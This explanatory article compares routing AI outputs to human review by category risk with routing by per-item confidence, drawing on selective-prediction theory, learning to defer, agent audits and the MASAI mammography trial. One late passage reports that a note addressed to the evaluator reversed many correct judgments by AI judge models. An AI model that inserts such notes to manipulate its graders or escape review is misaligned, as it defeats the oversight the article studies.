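# Sending AI Outputs to Human Review by Category Risk or by Per-Item Score

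## How AI outputs are chosen for human review

Companies, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to answer customers, sort reports of abuse and renew prescriptions. Many of these systems produce far more outputs than staff can read, so organizations need a routing policy, which is a rule for which outputs to escalate and which to accept automatically. Escalating an output means sending it to a person for a decision, before or after it takes effect. The usual policy gives each output a score, often the model's own confidence, and escalates outputs with worrying scores. A policy can also escalate by kind of input, based on how often the system gets that kind wrong and how much harm those errors cause.

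Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI assistant on its website. One customer asks how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old, and the assistant answers with 97 percent confidence. Another asks whether the local branch opens on Easter Monday, and the assistant answers with 60 percent confidence. If a pharmacist has time to check only one answer, then under a policy of checking the least confident answer, the pharmacist would check the one about opening hours. That looks like the wrong choice, because a mistake about opening hours leads to a wasted trip, while a mistake about the dose can put a child in hospital, and 97 percent confidence, even if accurate, allows for three wrong answers in every hundred. But the error rate matters as well as the topic. If the assistant copied its dose answers from an approved leaflet and got one in a million wrong, the pharmacist would do more good checking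 other answers, perhaps even those about opening hours.

### From input to final action

The customer's question is the input and the assistant's answer is the output. The routing policy either accepts the output, which then reaches the customer with no human involved, or puts it in a queue. A reviewer then approves, corrects or blocks the queued output, or hands it to a specialist, and that decision determines the final action. The review budget is the number of outputs reviewers can handle in a given period.

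The organisation defines its categories before anyone judges an output, so software can often identify the category from the input alone, for example when a question names a medicine. A per-item score describes one particular answer, so it usually can't be assigned until the AI has produced that answer.

People can review an output before or after its release. Review before release can prevent harm, but the customer has to wait for the reviewer's decision. Review after release lets the output take effect immediately, so it suits mistakes that can still be undone. Reviewing a sample of the automatically accepted outputs afterwards is also the only way to estimate how many were wrong, because those outputs never enter the review queue.

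Two Utah pilots start with a physician reviewing every AI-issued prescription and later move to reviewing samples. In the first, Legion Health uses AI to renew certain psychiatric prescriptions, mostly maintenance drugs for depression and anxiety. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the system more than 98 percent of the time. The next 1,000 requests are reviewed afterwards, and the required agreement rises to 99 percent. After that, review moves to monthly random samples. At any stage, patients go straight to a clinician if they show signs of suicidality, mania or severe adverse effects, are pregnant, or ask to see one. In the second pilot, Nolla Health's system prescribes acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*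 (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then checks daily after the fact in a stage covering 500, then reviews a weekly sample.

Legion's agreement thresholds set the amount of later review according to how often physicians agree with the system in early reviews. Agreement is an imperfect measure of correctness because a physician can make the same mistake as the system or approve an error in a hurry.

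Knowing why an item is in the queue also helps the reviewer. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a chain of language-model steps, each of which queries a model repeatedly until the answers settle on a label. A case can reach a clinician because a step reached its query limit without settling, or because the model was confident that the case needed a specialist. The system treats both alike, and the paper lists separating them as future work. The distinction matters to a clinician because the first reason means the label is in doubt, while the second means a person ought to handle the case however sure the model is.

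### The basic measures

The examples below are illustrative. Each covers a day when the pharmacy assistant gives 1,000 answers, and the unit of harm is the cost of one review.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-item score | A number attached to one output, such as the model's stated confidence or a classifier's probability of a violation | The opening-hours answer has a confidence of 60 percent |
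| Category | A group of inputs that the organisation defines before judging the output, by topic, user, language, action or setting | All questions about doses |
| Category risk | The measured expected harm per output in a category: error rate times the average harm of an error | Dose answers are wrong 2 percent of the time and an average error costs 500 reviews, so the risk is 10 reviews per answer |
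| Coverage | The share of outputs accepted without human review | The policy accepts 900 of the 1,000 answers: 90 percent |
| Selective risk | The error rate among the outputs accepted without human review | 18 of those 900 are wrong: 2 percent |
| Calibration | The property that outputs scored at 90 percent are right about 90 percent of the time | Of 200 answers scored at 90 percent, about 180 are right |
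| AUROC | The chance that a score ranks a random correct output above a random wrong one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | At 0.8, the correct answer has the higher score in four pairs out of five |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is easy to confuse with calibration. An assistant that gives every answer a confidence of 90 percent, and is right 90 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because its scores don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Conversely, a badly overconfident model can still have a high AUROC if it scores its wrong answers lower than its right ones.

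Selective risk also has a limitation, since a figure of 2 percent does not show whether the 18 wrong answers were about doses or opening hours.

### Chow's rule and selective prediction

The theory began with machines that read printed characters. Worn type and electrical noise made some characters hard to recognise, and Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated the machine's choice as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a penalty to each consequence in advance, then minimises the expected penalty. Chow also considered a variant that fixes the share of characters the machine may reject and minimises the errors among the rest. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the optimum rule for rejecting characters and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

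Applied to review, the rule is short. Let p be the probability that the output is correct, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Accepting the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and escalating it costs c. So:

escalate when (1 − p) × L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, c/L is one quarter, and the policy should accept only outputs with more than 75 percent confidence. Accepting an answer at 80 percent confidence has an expected cost of 0.8 reviews, so it is accepted, while accepting one at 70 percent would have an expected cost of 1.2 reviews, so it goes to a person.

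L and c are hard to state in the same units, since the organisation pays wages for reviews, while errors may injure its customers. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared Chow's version with two others that avoid this problem. An organisation can cap the selective risk and seek the largest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and seek the smallest selective risk. They proved that all three versions lead to the same strategy, which is to calculate the expected loss for each input, accept inputs below a threshold and escalate those above it, with a random draw for ties where necessary.

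When the review budget fixes the coverage, a score only has to put the outputs in the right order, which AUROC measures. When the threshold comes from costs, the score also has to be accurate in absolute terms, at least near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a review cost of 0.2 and an error cost of 1, where the rule accepts an output if its probability of being correct is above 80 percent. The decision is therefore the same whether the true probability is 88 or 96 percent.

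Outputs should be prioritized for review by expected loss, which gives the same order as confidence only if every error costs the same. In the pharmacy, if a wrong dose costs as much as 500 reviews, a dose answer at 97 percent confidence has an expected cost of 0.03 × 500 = 15 reviews. If a wrong opening time costs about as much as one review, an answer at 60 percent confidence has an expected cost of 0.4 reviews. Escalating only when the expected cost exceeds that of one review means checking dose answers below 99.8 percent confidence and never checking opening hours. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on the economics of deliberately limited AI systems, concludes that an escalation threshold must change with the stakes and calls a system whose threshold cannot change "mis-built".

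Selective prediction is the study of how much accuracy a system can gain by declining some inputs. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) formally defined coverage, the share of inputs a system answers, and risk, its error rate on those answers, and studied which combinations are possible. An operator might set an error rate of 2 percent and want the largest coverage that meets it. They also studied whether a system can avoid errors entirely, in a simplified setting where some perfect rule exists. If that rule belongs to a finite list, a learner can succeed by keeping every rule that fits the training examples and answering only where all of them agree. It declines a smaller share of inputs as the examples accumulate. If the list is infinite, this approach can fail completely, and they constructed a case with straight-line boundaries in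 which any learner that guarantees zero errors must decline every input. Real tasks are messier than this setting, so an organisation that wants a very low error rate on answered inputs should expect lower coverage.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to answer. The input may be ambiguous, meaning that it fits several answers, or novel, meaning that it is unlike the training data. A reviewer can often settle an ambiguous case immediately, but a series of novel cases may mean that the organisation needs a new category.

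Averages over all inputs can also mislead. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, applied confidence thresholds to five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as coverage fell, but the gains were very uneven across groups. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, cutting coverage to 50 percent raised accuracy from 77 to 95 percent in the second-worst group but only from 65 to 75 percent in the worst. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell. Routing by category would not automatically fix this, because Jones and colleagues defined their groups partly by the correct answer, which an organisation does not know when it routes the input.

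### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to review and doesn't account for how often the reviewer is wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) account for the reviewer's errors in *Predict Responsibly*. Their approach, which they named learning to defer, trains a model to minimise the combined errors of the model and the human. Their example is a system that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the uncertain machine. They also proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs in which the human's expected loss is the same on every input.

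Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors count equally and review is free, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that input. Their framework also allows for a cost of asking the expert. In the notation above, if the reviewer is right with probability h, the policy should escalate when (h − p) × L > c. With a perfect reviewer, this reduces to Chow's rule. If the reviewer is right 90 percent of the time and an error still costs four times as much as a review, the threshold drops from 75 to 65 percent. This assumes that the reviewer decides independently of the AI's answer. A reviewer who sees that answer first may go along with it, in which case the figure to measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs sent to reviewers that they correct.

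One of Mozannar and Sontag's examples comes close to routing by category. The data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier is too simple to handle both. The best arrangement trains the classifier on the smaller group and sends all of the larger group to the expert, however confident the classifier might be on it.

Later work has moved towards real workplaces. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes extensions to several experts and to numerical predictions. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) added unequal error costs and a cap on each reviewer's workload, and reduced the cost of errors in fraud detection by an average of 8.4 percent. They object to Mozannar and Sontag's approach of training the classifier and the deferral rule together, because a classifier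 trained that way is weakest on the cases meant for people, and the organisation depends on it for those cases whenever staff are away. The evidence is limited because Alves and colleagues tested their method on nine simulated fraud analysts. Simulated decision-makers are common in this literature.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It proposes ranking outputs for review by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer can act on the error, how much the error matters and what the review costs. In a benchmark test where 20 percent of outputs could be reviewed, this ranking nearly tied with a ranking by risk alone on one measure. It did better on another, under the benchmark's own assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

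### Three routing policies

A score-only policy sets one threshold for all outputs. The pharmacy might escalate any answer below 75 percent confidence. The pharmacist would then review a low-confidence answer about opening hours, while a high-confidence answer about a dose would go out unchecked.

A category-only policy ignores the score. The *Usage Policy* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets for its customers has such a rule. A qualified person must meaningfully review any AI recommendation on an individual's treatment or medication, "including dose", before it reaches someone who might rely on it. An answer with 99.9 percent confidence needs the same review as one with 50 percent. A rule like this can be based on judgement alone, but a policy based on category risk also needs measured error rates.

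A combined policy uses both category and score. It might send certain categories to a person every time and apply a threshold to the rest, or it might give each category its own threshold, as Chow's rule does when L varies between categories. The two simpler policies are limiting cases. If L is the same for every error, the thresholds are the same and only the score matters. If the score doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones within a category, the best available estimate of p is the category's accuracy, so (1 − p) × L becomes the category risk and the policy escalates the whole category or none of it. Which policy an organisation should adopt therefore depends a good deal on whether its score can identify the wrong answers within a category.

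## Testing whether a per-item score can find the errors

A per-item score helps with routing only if wrong outputs tend to score lower than right ones. Published results on this vary widely. In some tests, a model's stated confidence predicts errors no better than chance. In one large medical trial, a score let radiologists do 44 percent fewer readings while finding more cancers. An organisation therefore has to test its score on its own inputs before it sets a threshold.

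### Running the test

The organisation draws a random sample of outputs from real use, and qualified staff decide which are wrong. The staff should not see the scores, because a score of 97 percent may sway them. The sample has to include high-scoring outputs, which an existing policy may have accepted without review. The precision of the result depends more on the number of errors in the sample than on the number of outputs. If the pharmacy assistant gets 2 percent of answers wrong, 1,000 labelled answers contain only about 20 errors. If the AUROC measured on those 20 errors is 0.75, the true value could easily be 0.65 or 0.85.

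The next step is to sort the outputs by score and count the errors. The table below uses invented figures for a weaker assistant, which gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Error rate in this band | Selective risk if the policy accepts this band and all higher ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | 500 | 15 | 3.0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 85 to 94 percent | 200 | 15 | 7.5 percent | 4.3 percent |
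| 70 to 84 percent | 150 | 20 | 13.3 percent | 5.9 percent |
| Below 70 percent | 150 | 50 | 33.3 percent | 10.0 percent |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. A useless score would give a flat curve at 10 percent. Reviewing the lowest band sends 15 percent of the answers, and half of the errors, to a pharmacist. The AUROC is about 0.77. A pharmacist who reviewed half of the answers would still miss 15 errors, because the assistant was highly confident in them.

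To check calibration, the organisation compares the average stated confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. Two thirds of the answers in the lowest band are right, so if their stated confidence averages 60 percent, the assistant is slightly underconfident there. The organisation can fix this by replacing the stated figure with the band's measured accuracy, but this does not improve the ranking of the answers.

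The threshold that performs best on a sample does so partly by chance, so the organisation should choose it on one half of the labelled cases and check it on the other half, without adjusting it afterwards. The check should also allow for chance, because even if 300 accepted outputs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent.

Repeating the test inside each category is also worthwhile, because a score can look good overall while only separating easy topics from hard ones. Suppose the assistant answers 500 questions about opening hours, each with 99 percent confidence, and gets them all right. It also answers 500 questions about doses, each with 90 percent confidence, and gets 50 wrong. The overall AUROC is 0.76, about the same as in the table. Among the dose answers it is 0.5, so the score doesn't help the pharmacist find the wrong doses.

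### READY: sixteen agents on clinical audits

In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 16 AI agents. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is a method from the evaluation and data company Scale AI for finding how much human review an agent needs to reach a given reliability.

Each agent audited the same 750 patient cases. In one type of case, the agent has to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To do this, it establishes the patient's earlier level of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), follows that level after the scan, checks for chronic dialysis and applies the clinical criteria. The correct answer can be yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. The agent gives one of these answers and states its confidence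 as a percentage.

The routing policy accepts verdicts at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. On the first half, they looked for the threshold that required the least review while meeting a target of 76 percent correct final verdicts plus a safety margin of 5 percentage points. They then tested that threshold on the second half, where the policy passed only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on the share of correct verdicts was at least 76 percent. Over a range of targets, 95 percent of policies passed with the margin and 46 percent without it.

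AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, so the stated confidences carried only a little information. The more accurate agents were no better at giving their own errors low scores (the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.12), so two agents with nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of review. Without help, Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 72.5 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 72.8 percent, but to meet the target, a clinician had to review 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's cases and 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's.

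The overall reliability is a weighted average:

reliability = coverage × accuracy of accepted outputs + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' success rate.

For Sonnet 5 this comes to 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86 percent. A policy can pass the test and still leave many errors that nobody checks. About 16 percent of the verdicts that Sonnet 5's policy accepted were wrong, as were about 22 percent of those that GPT-5.4's policy accepted.

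The table shows the two agents with four others that behaved in instructive ways.

| Agent | Accuracy without review | AUROC | Share reviewed at the 76 percent target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5 percent | 0.681 | 29.6 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8 percent | 0.601 | 39.2 percent |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4 percent | 0.711 | 61.9 percent |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4 percent | 0.676 | 33.9 percent |
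| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9 percent | 0.563 | 100 percent |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7 percent | 0.652 | 10.9 percent, but failed the check |

Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC of all 16 agents, yet it needed nearly twice as much review as MiniMax-M3, which was equally accurate. This is because a threshold can only fall between values that an agent outputs. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target, giving 87 percent reliability but requiring extra review. Gemini-3.1-Pro output only five different values, and it could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2 percent on the second half, just above the target, but its lower bound was 72.5 percent.

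Because of these jumps, the share reviewed at a single target is a rough way to compare agents. Chatrath and colleagues also report the smallest share reviewed at which each agent reached a given reliability on the second half. To reach 80 percent reliability, Sonnet 5 needed 12 percent review and GPT-5.4 needed 29 percent. To reach 85 percent, they needed 30 and 59 percent, respectively. The gap between the two agents is therefore larger than in the headline comparison.

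Chatrath and colleagues did not have clinicians review cases in this test. They assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of escalated cases right, and the results depend heavily on that figure. Under that assumption, the policies needed to send 53 percent of cases to review, averaged over all agents and targets. If reviewers are right only 80 percent of the time, the average rises to 76 percent, and GPT-5.4's share at the 76 percent target rises from 39 to 69 percent. With perfect reviewers, the average falls to 39 percent. The assumption also caps the result, since no policy here can be more reliable than its reviewers. A single success rate is probably too generous for low-confidence cases, which may be hard for clinicians as well, and Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the rate could vary with the cases selected.

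The amount of review also depends on what counts as an error. In 22 percent of the runs, the agent made a disqualifying mistake in how it reached its verdict, sometimes even though the verdict was right. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, AUROC hardly changed, but the average review rate rose from 53 to 70 percent.

### One threshold for every verdict

Chatrath and colleagues use the same threshold for all four verdicts and defend this choice with figures pooled over the 16 agents.

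| Verdict | Share correct | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC within the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 85.6 percent | 89.4 percent | 4 points | 0.639 |
| No | 65.7 percent | 89.1 percent | 23 points | 0.611 |
| Indeterminate, lack of data | 54.4 percent | 83.9 percent | 30 points | 0.614 |
| Indeterminate, medically ambiguous | 33.6 percent | 79.7 percent | 46 points | 0.668 |

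The last column shows that correct cases still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones within each verdict, so the score adds information beyond the verdict. From this they conclude that a single threshold is "not discarding information that a class-conditional rule would recover".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the last column shows only that the score adds information to the verdict. Testing whether the verdict also adds information to the score requires comparing verdicts at the same level of confidence. The averages suggest that the verdict adds a lot. Agents were about 89 percent confident in both "yes" and "no", but "yes" was right 20 percentage points more often. Under Chow's rule with the earlier threshold of 75 percent, a typical "yes" would pass and a typical "no" would not, but a single threshold on stated confidence treats them the same.

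Chatrath and colleagues supply the best evidence against their own argument. As a control, they tried a policy that sends every indeterminate verdict to a clinician and applies a confidence threshold to the rest. It needed slightly less review on average, 48.9 percent against 53.0 percent, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. To reach 80 percent reliability, the control needed more review for 10 of the 16 agents but still less on average. They accept that a policy free to use both sources of information would beat either one.

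Their remaining objections to the control are that it sets a minimum amount of review and that it relies on indeterminate verdicts being unreliable, which could change without anyone noticing. The first is a real limitation, but the second applies equally to a confidence threshold, which also relies on a relationship measured in past cases. The remedy for both methods is to keep labelling a sample of outputs.

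The READY results support only the point that one confidence figure can mean very different things in different groups of cases. They don't test categories directly, because the four verdicts are classes of output and categories are groups of inputs. A direct test would group the audits by question, with kidney injury after a CT scan as one group.

### When stated confidence is no guide

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small language model that Apple builds into its devices and opens to app developers. Unlike READY's agents, this model hardly varied its stated confidence, which averaged 98.8 percent on factual questions. The AUROC on those questions was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and 68 percent of the answers were both wrong and given with at least 80 percent confidence. Three other small models had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52, so the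 problem isn't peculiar to Apple. No threshold on such a score would usefully separate wrong answers from right ones.

Reading the answers doesn't help either. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones, using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging and readability. Its AUROC was only 0.55.

Asking the model the same question several times worked much better. With five samples per question, agreement among the answers gave an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia questions and 0.79 on mathematical word problems. A system that withheld an answer when the samples disagreed cut confident made-up answers from 75 to 3 percent and raised accuracy on the questions it did answer from 43 to 83 percent. However, this takes several times the computation, and the system answers fewer questions. Checking for agreement also misses mistakes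 the model makes every time.

### Letting the model decide when to escalate

Some organisations skip the explicit score and ask the model itself whether to go ahead or call a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on this choice. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The main tasks were predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic and which of two films a user would prefer.

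In the basic version, the model also received a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that a lender approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the hint, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalates half the time. It was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two models the estimate was above 100 percent, so they tended to escalate even when the hint left hardly any doubt. Neither size nor model family predicted the result. If a company swaps one model for another, its review queue could therefore become several times longer or shorter, even if the instructions stay the same.

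They then removed the hint and compared each model's escalation rate with its earlier behaviour to infer a rough self-estimate of its accuracy, since the models never stated a number. These self-estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation, or 66 percent. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80 percent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan applications and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments. It would therefore send staff loan applications it could handle and let through mistakes about toxic comments.

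When an error was counted as four times as bad as an escalation, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 65 percent of the time. Telling it this ratio and giving it more room to reason raised that to 87 percent. The same two changes together raised Qwen3.5-9B from 62 to 79 percent, but either one alone had almost no effect on that model.

Fine-tuning worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, work out the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. It then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which it had not seen in training. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84 percent because it made up accuracy figures. The model had learned Chow's arithmetic, but it still needed the hint for the accuracy figure. That figure was a measured rate for a group of similar inputs,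 which is much like a category's error rate.

### Building a better score

An organisation with labelled data can train a separate model to predict when the main one is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Most of them work at Zefr, which sells moderation technology. Their predictor is a linear model that combines several signals, including the language model's stated confidence and the probabilities it assigned to its chosen label and to the alternatives. The predictor also uses whether the language model marked a case as inconclusive, either because evidence was missing or because the policy didn't cover it. They chose the escalation threshold on validation data and applied it to a separate test set.

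The method worked well on 1,680 English texts. With GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, AUROC rose from 0.84 for the best single signal to 0.93, and escalations fell from 331 to 148 out of about 900 test items. Results were mixed on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, where AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Bachar and colleagues also report large cost savings, such as 71 percent for GPT-4o-mini on text, but these figures are too favourable. Their formula correctly leaves out the cost of an error once a reviewer has seen it, but then subtracts that cost again. Even with this advantage, escalating on the videos cost more than accepting everything for two of the nine language models. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, so an organisation using newer models would have to repeat the test and get fresh labels, since the predictor learns from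 past mistakes.

They also found that asking the moderating model to reason step by step before answering inflated its confidence and worsened its calibration, so they left those runs out of the main results. More reasoning did help in the escalation experiment above, where the models had an accuracy figure and a cost ratio to reason about. Whether reasoning improves a score seems to depend on the information the model is given.

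People disagree about what counts as hate speech, so a wrong answer in moderation is sometimes hard to define. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, therefore tried to predict human disagreement. They gave GPT-5.4 Nano five roles, such as protecting people from harm or defending free expression. In each role, the model decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. They then sorted comments by whether at least four of the five roles agreed and whether the justifications were similar. They treated similar reasons with opposite conclusions as the clearest sign that a person should decide.

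On 1,000 comments, this method identified those with the most disagreement among human annotators with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for counting the five votes and 0.61 for stated confidence. Its advantage over a simpler comparison of the justifications depended on the agents' different roles, and vanished when all five had the same instructions.

The method is not yet ready to serve as a routing policy. The roles failed to reach four-fifths agreement on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so escalating every disagreement would send most comments to people. Wawer and Chudziak consider the 41 comments where the roles agreed for similar reasons candidates for automation, but these had more human disagreement on average than the 197 where the roles agreed for different reasons. The method also predicts human disagreement rather than error. If a moderator is plainly wrong about a comment on which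 all the annotators agree, this test would not count it as a case to find.

### Using a threshold on new inputs

A threshold chosen on one set of inputs may send far more items to review on another. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) gives an example in which escalated items go to a stronger AI instead of a person. The study covers 14 decision models, which return probabilities for fixed questions without writing text. Their main task was to judge which of two AI answers was better. Two of the strongest, Jev and pplx-decider, passed their low-confidence judgments to Claude Opus 5.5, a larger and more expensive model. Subramanian fixed the thresholds on separate development data.

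On LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark, escalating 17 percent of the items was enough to match the 91.7 percent accuracy of Opus alone. On JudgeBench, which tests whether answers to hard questions are correct, the systems escalated 41 to 60 percent and still finished 2 to 3 points below Opus. The per-item scores were good by the standards of this section, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.90, and Jev was the best calibrated judge tested. But a manager who planned staffing from the LLMBar result would have needed two to four times as many reviewers than planned for work like JudgeBench.

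The same threshold can also have different effects on different questions. Subramanian asked a smaller model, Kev-4B, to check records of AI agents using websites. It was good at spotting agents that repeated themselves, with an AUROC of 0.93. But the probability it gave that an agent had caused an unintended side effect never rose above 0.425. A threshold of 0.5 copied from the first question to the second would have flagged nothing, with no visible sign that the check had failed.

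Scores can also vary between runs. When Subramanian sent identical requests twice, the probabilities from one model moved by as much as 0.11, enough to move an output near the threshold across it. Some scores are also easy to manipulate. Adding a note addressed to the evaluator reversed fewer than 5 percent of correct judgments for five of the models but 17 to 49 percent for the other nine. An organisation whose users have a reason to avoid review, as people who post banned content do, should test for manipulation before relying on a model that reads their text.

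### Mammography, where a score worked

The strongest evidence for routing by score comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

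Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings. The largest possible reduction was about 50 percent, because every examination had at least one reader. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the standard group.

The harder test is how many cancers the screening missed. Some of these appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity, the share of women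 without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

The extra cancers found can't be attributed to the score alone, because the radiologists also saw the marks on the images. The trial compared two complete procedures and did not separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks. The workload result, however, comes directly from the routing.

Several features of screening favour a score. Every examination involves looking for cancer in the same kind of image, and a missed cancer is serious in any of them, so dividing the inputs by topic would gain little. The software was built for this one task, whereas a general language model produces confidence scores on any subject. Missed cancers also tend to come to light within a couple of years, so researchers can count the errors among low-scoring examinations. Even when the score was low, one radiologist still read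 the images, but in the pharmacy an answer with a high enough confidence would reach the customer without human review.

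## Choosing between category, score and a combined rule

Most organisations handle more varied outputs than a breast-screening programme does, and some of their errors do far more harm than others. In principle, the best policy for such outputs uses both category and score. A category-only policy can work almost as well when one category accounts for most of the harm, and it needs much less data.

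### The value of a review

A review prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. The expected benefit of reviewing one output is therefore:

value of a review = e × L × k

Reviewing an output prevents an expected harm of e × k × L, where e is the probability that the output is wrong given its score and category, k is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and L is the harm of an error. The organisation should escalate the output when this value exceeds c, the cost of the reviewer's time, or equivalently when e > c / (k × L). If reviewers catch every error, k = 1 and this is Chow's rule.

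If a wrong dose costs as much as 500 reviews and the pharmacist catches 80 percent of wrong doses, the pharmacy should escalate any dose answer with more than a 0.25 percent chance of being wrong. If the pharmacist catches only 20 percent, the threshold rises to 1 percent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It also shows that if errors cost little enough or reviewers are unreliable enough, even items with the lowest possible confidence aren't worth reviewing.

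The formula ignores the errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose an assistant is right 99 percent of the time, and reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors but wrongly change 1 percent of its correct answers. In 10,000 reviews, they fix 80 errors and introduce 99. A reviewer who ignores the AI's answer and is right with probability h fixes a share h of the AI's errors and replaces a share 1 − h of its correct answers with wrong ones. The net gain in accuracy is e × h − (1 − e) × (1 − h), which simplifies to h − p, where p = 1 − e is the probability that the AI is right. This is the gain in Mozannar and Sontag's rule, so the two approaches agree once the formula subtracts the errors that reviewers introduce.

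Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested this break-even point on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon on a given day. The model was right on about 93 percent of the days their policy escalated. Passing those days to a simulated reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7 to 91.3 percent, while a reviewer who was right 95 percent of the time raised it to 93.6 percent. For the same reason, it can be better to leave some inputs to the machine even when staff are plentiful. In a galaxy-classification experiment in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), the policy left some images to the model although it could have sent them all to people.

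L can depend on the answer as well as the topic. In Yu and colleagues' main scenario, missing a dangerously warm day is weighted as heavily as 100 reviews, and a false alarm as heavily as three. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "cool enough" needs review if it has more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, while a prediction of "too warm" needs review only if that chance is above 33 percent.

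The catch rate can vary too, since some errors are easier to fix than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* scores each type of error by how easily a reviewer could correct it. A wrong number is easy to fix from the cited table, while an overstated conclusion may need rewriting. In its test, half of 720 answers were wrong and reviewers could check 144. Ranking by risk alone put about 43 fixable errors in the queue, compared with about 102 when ranking by the full product. However, ranking by the full product left a greater total severity of errors unreviewed, because the benchmark's most severe errors were also among the hardest to fix. The severity and fixability figures are assumptions, not measurements of real reviewers.

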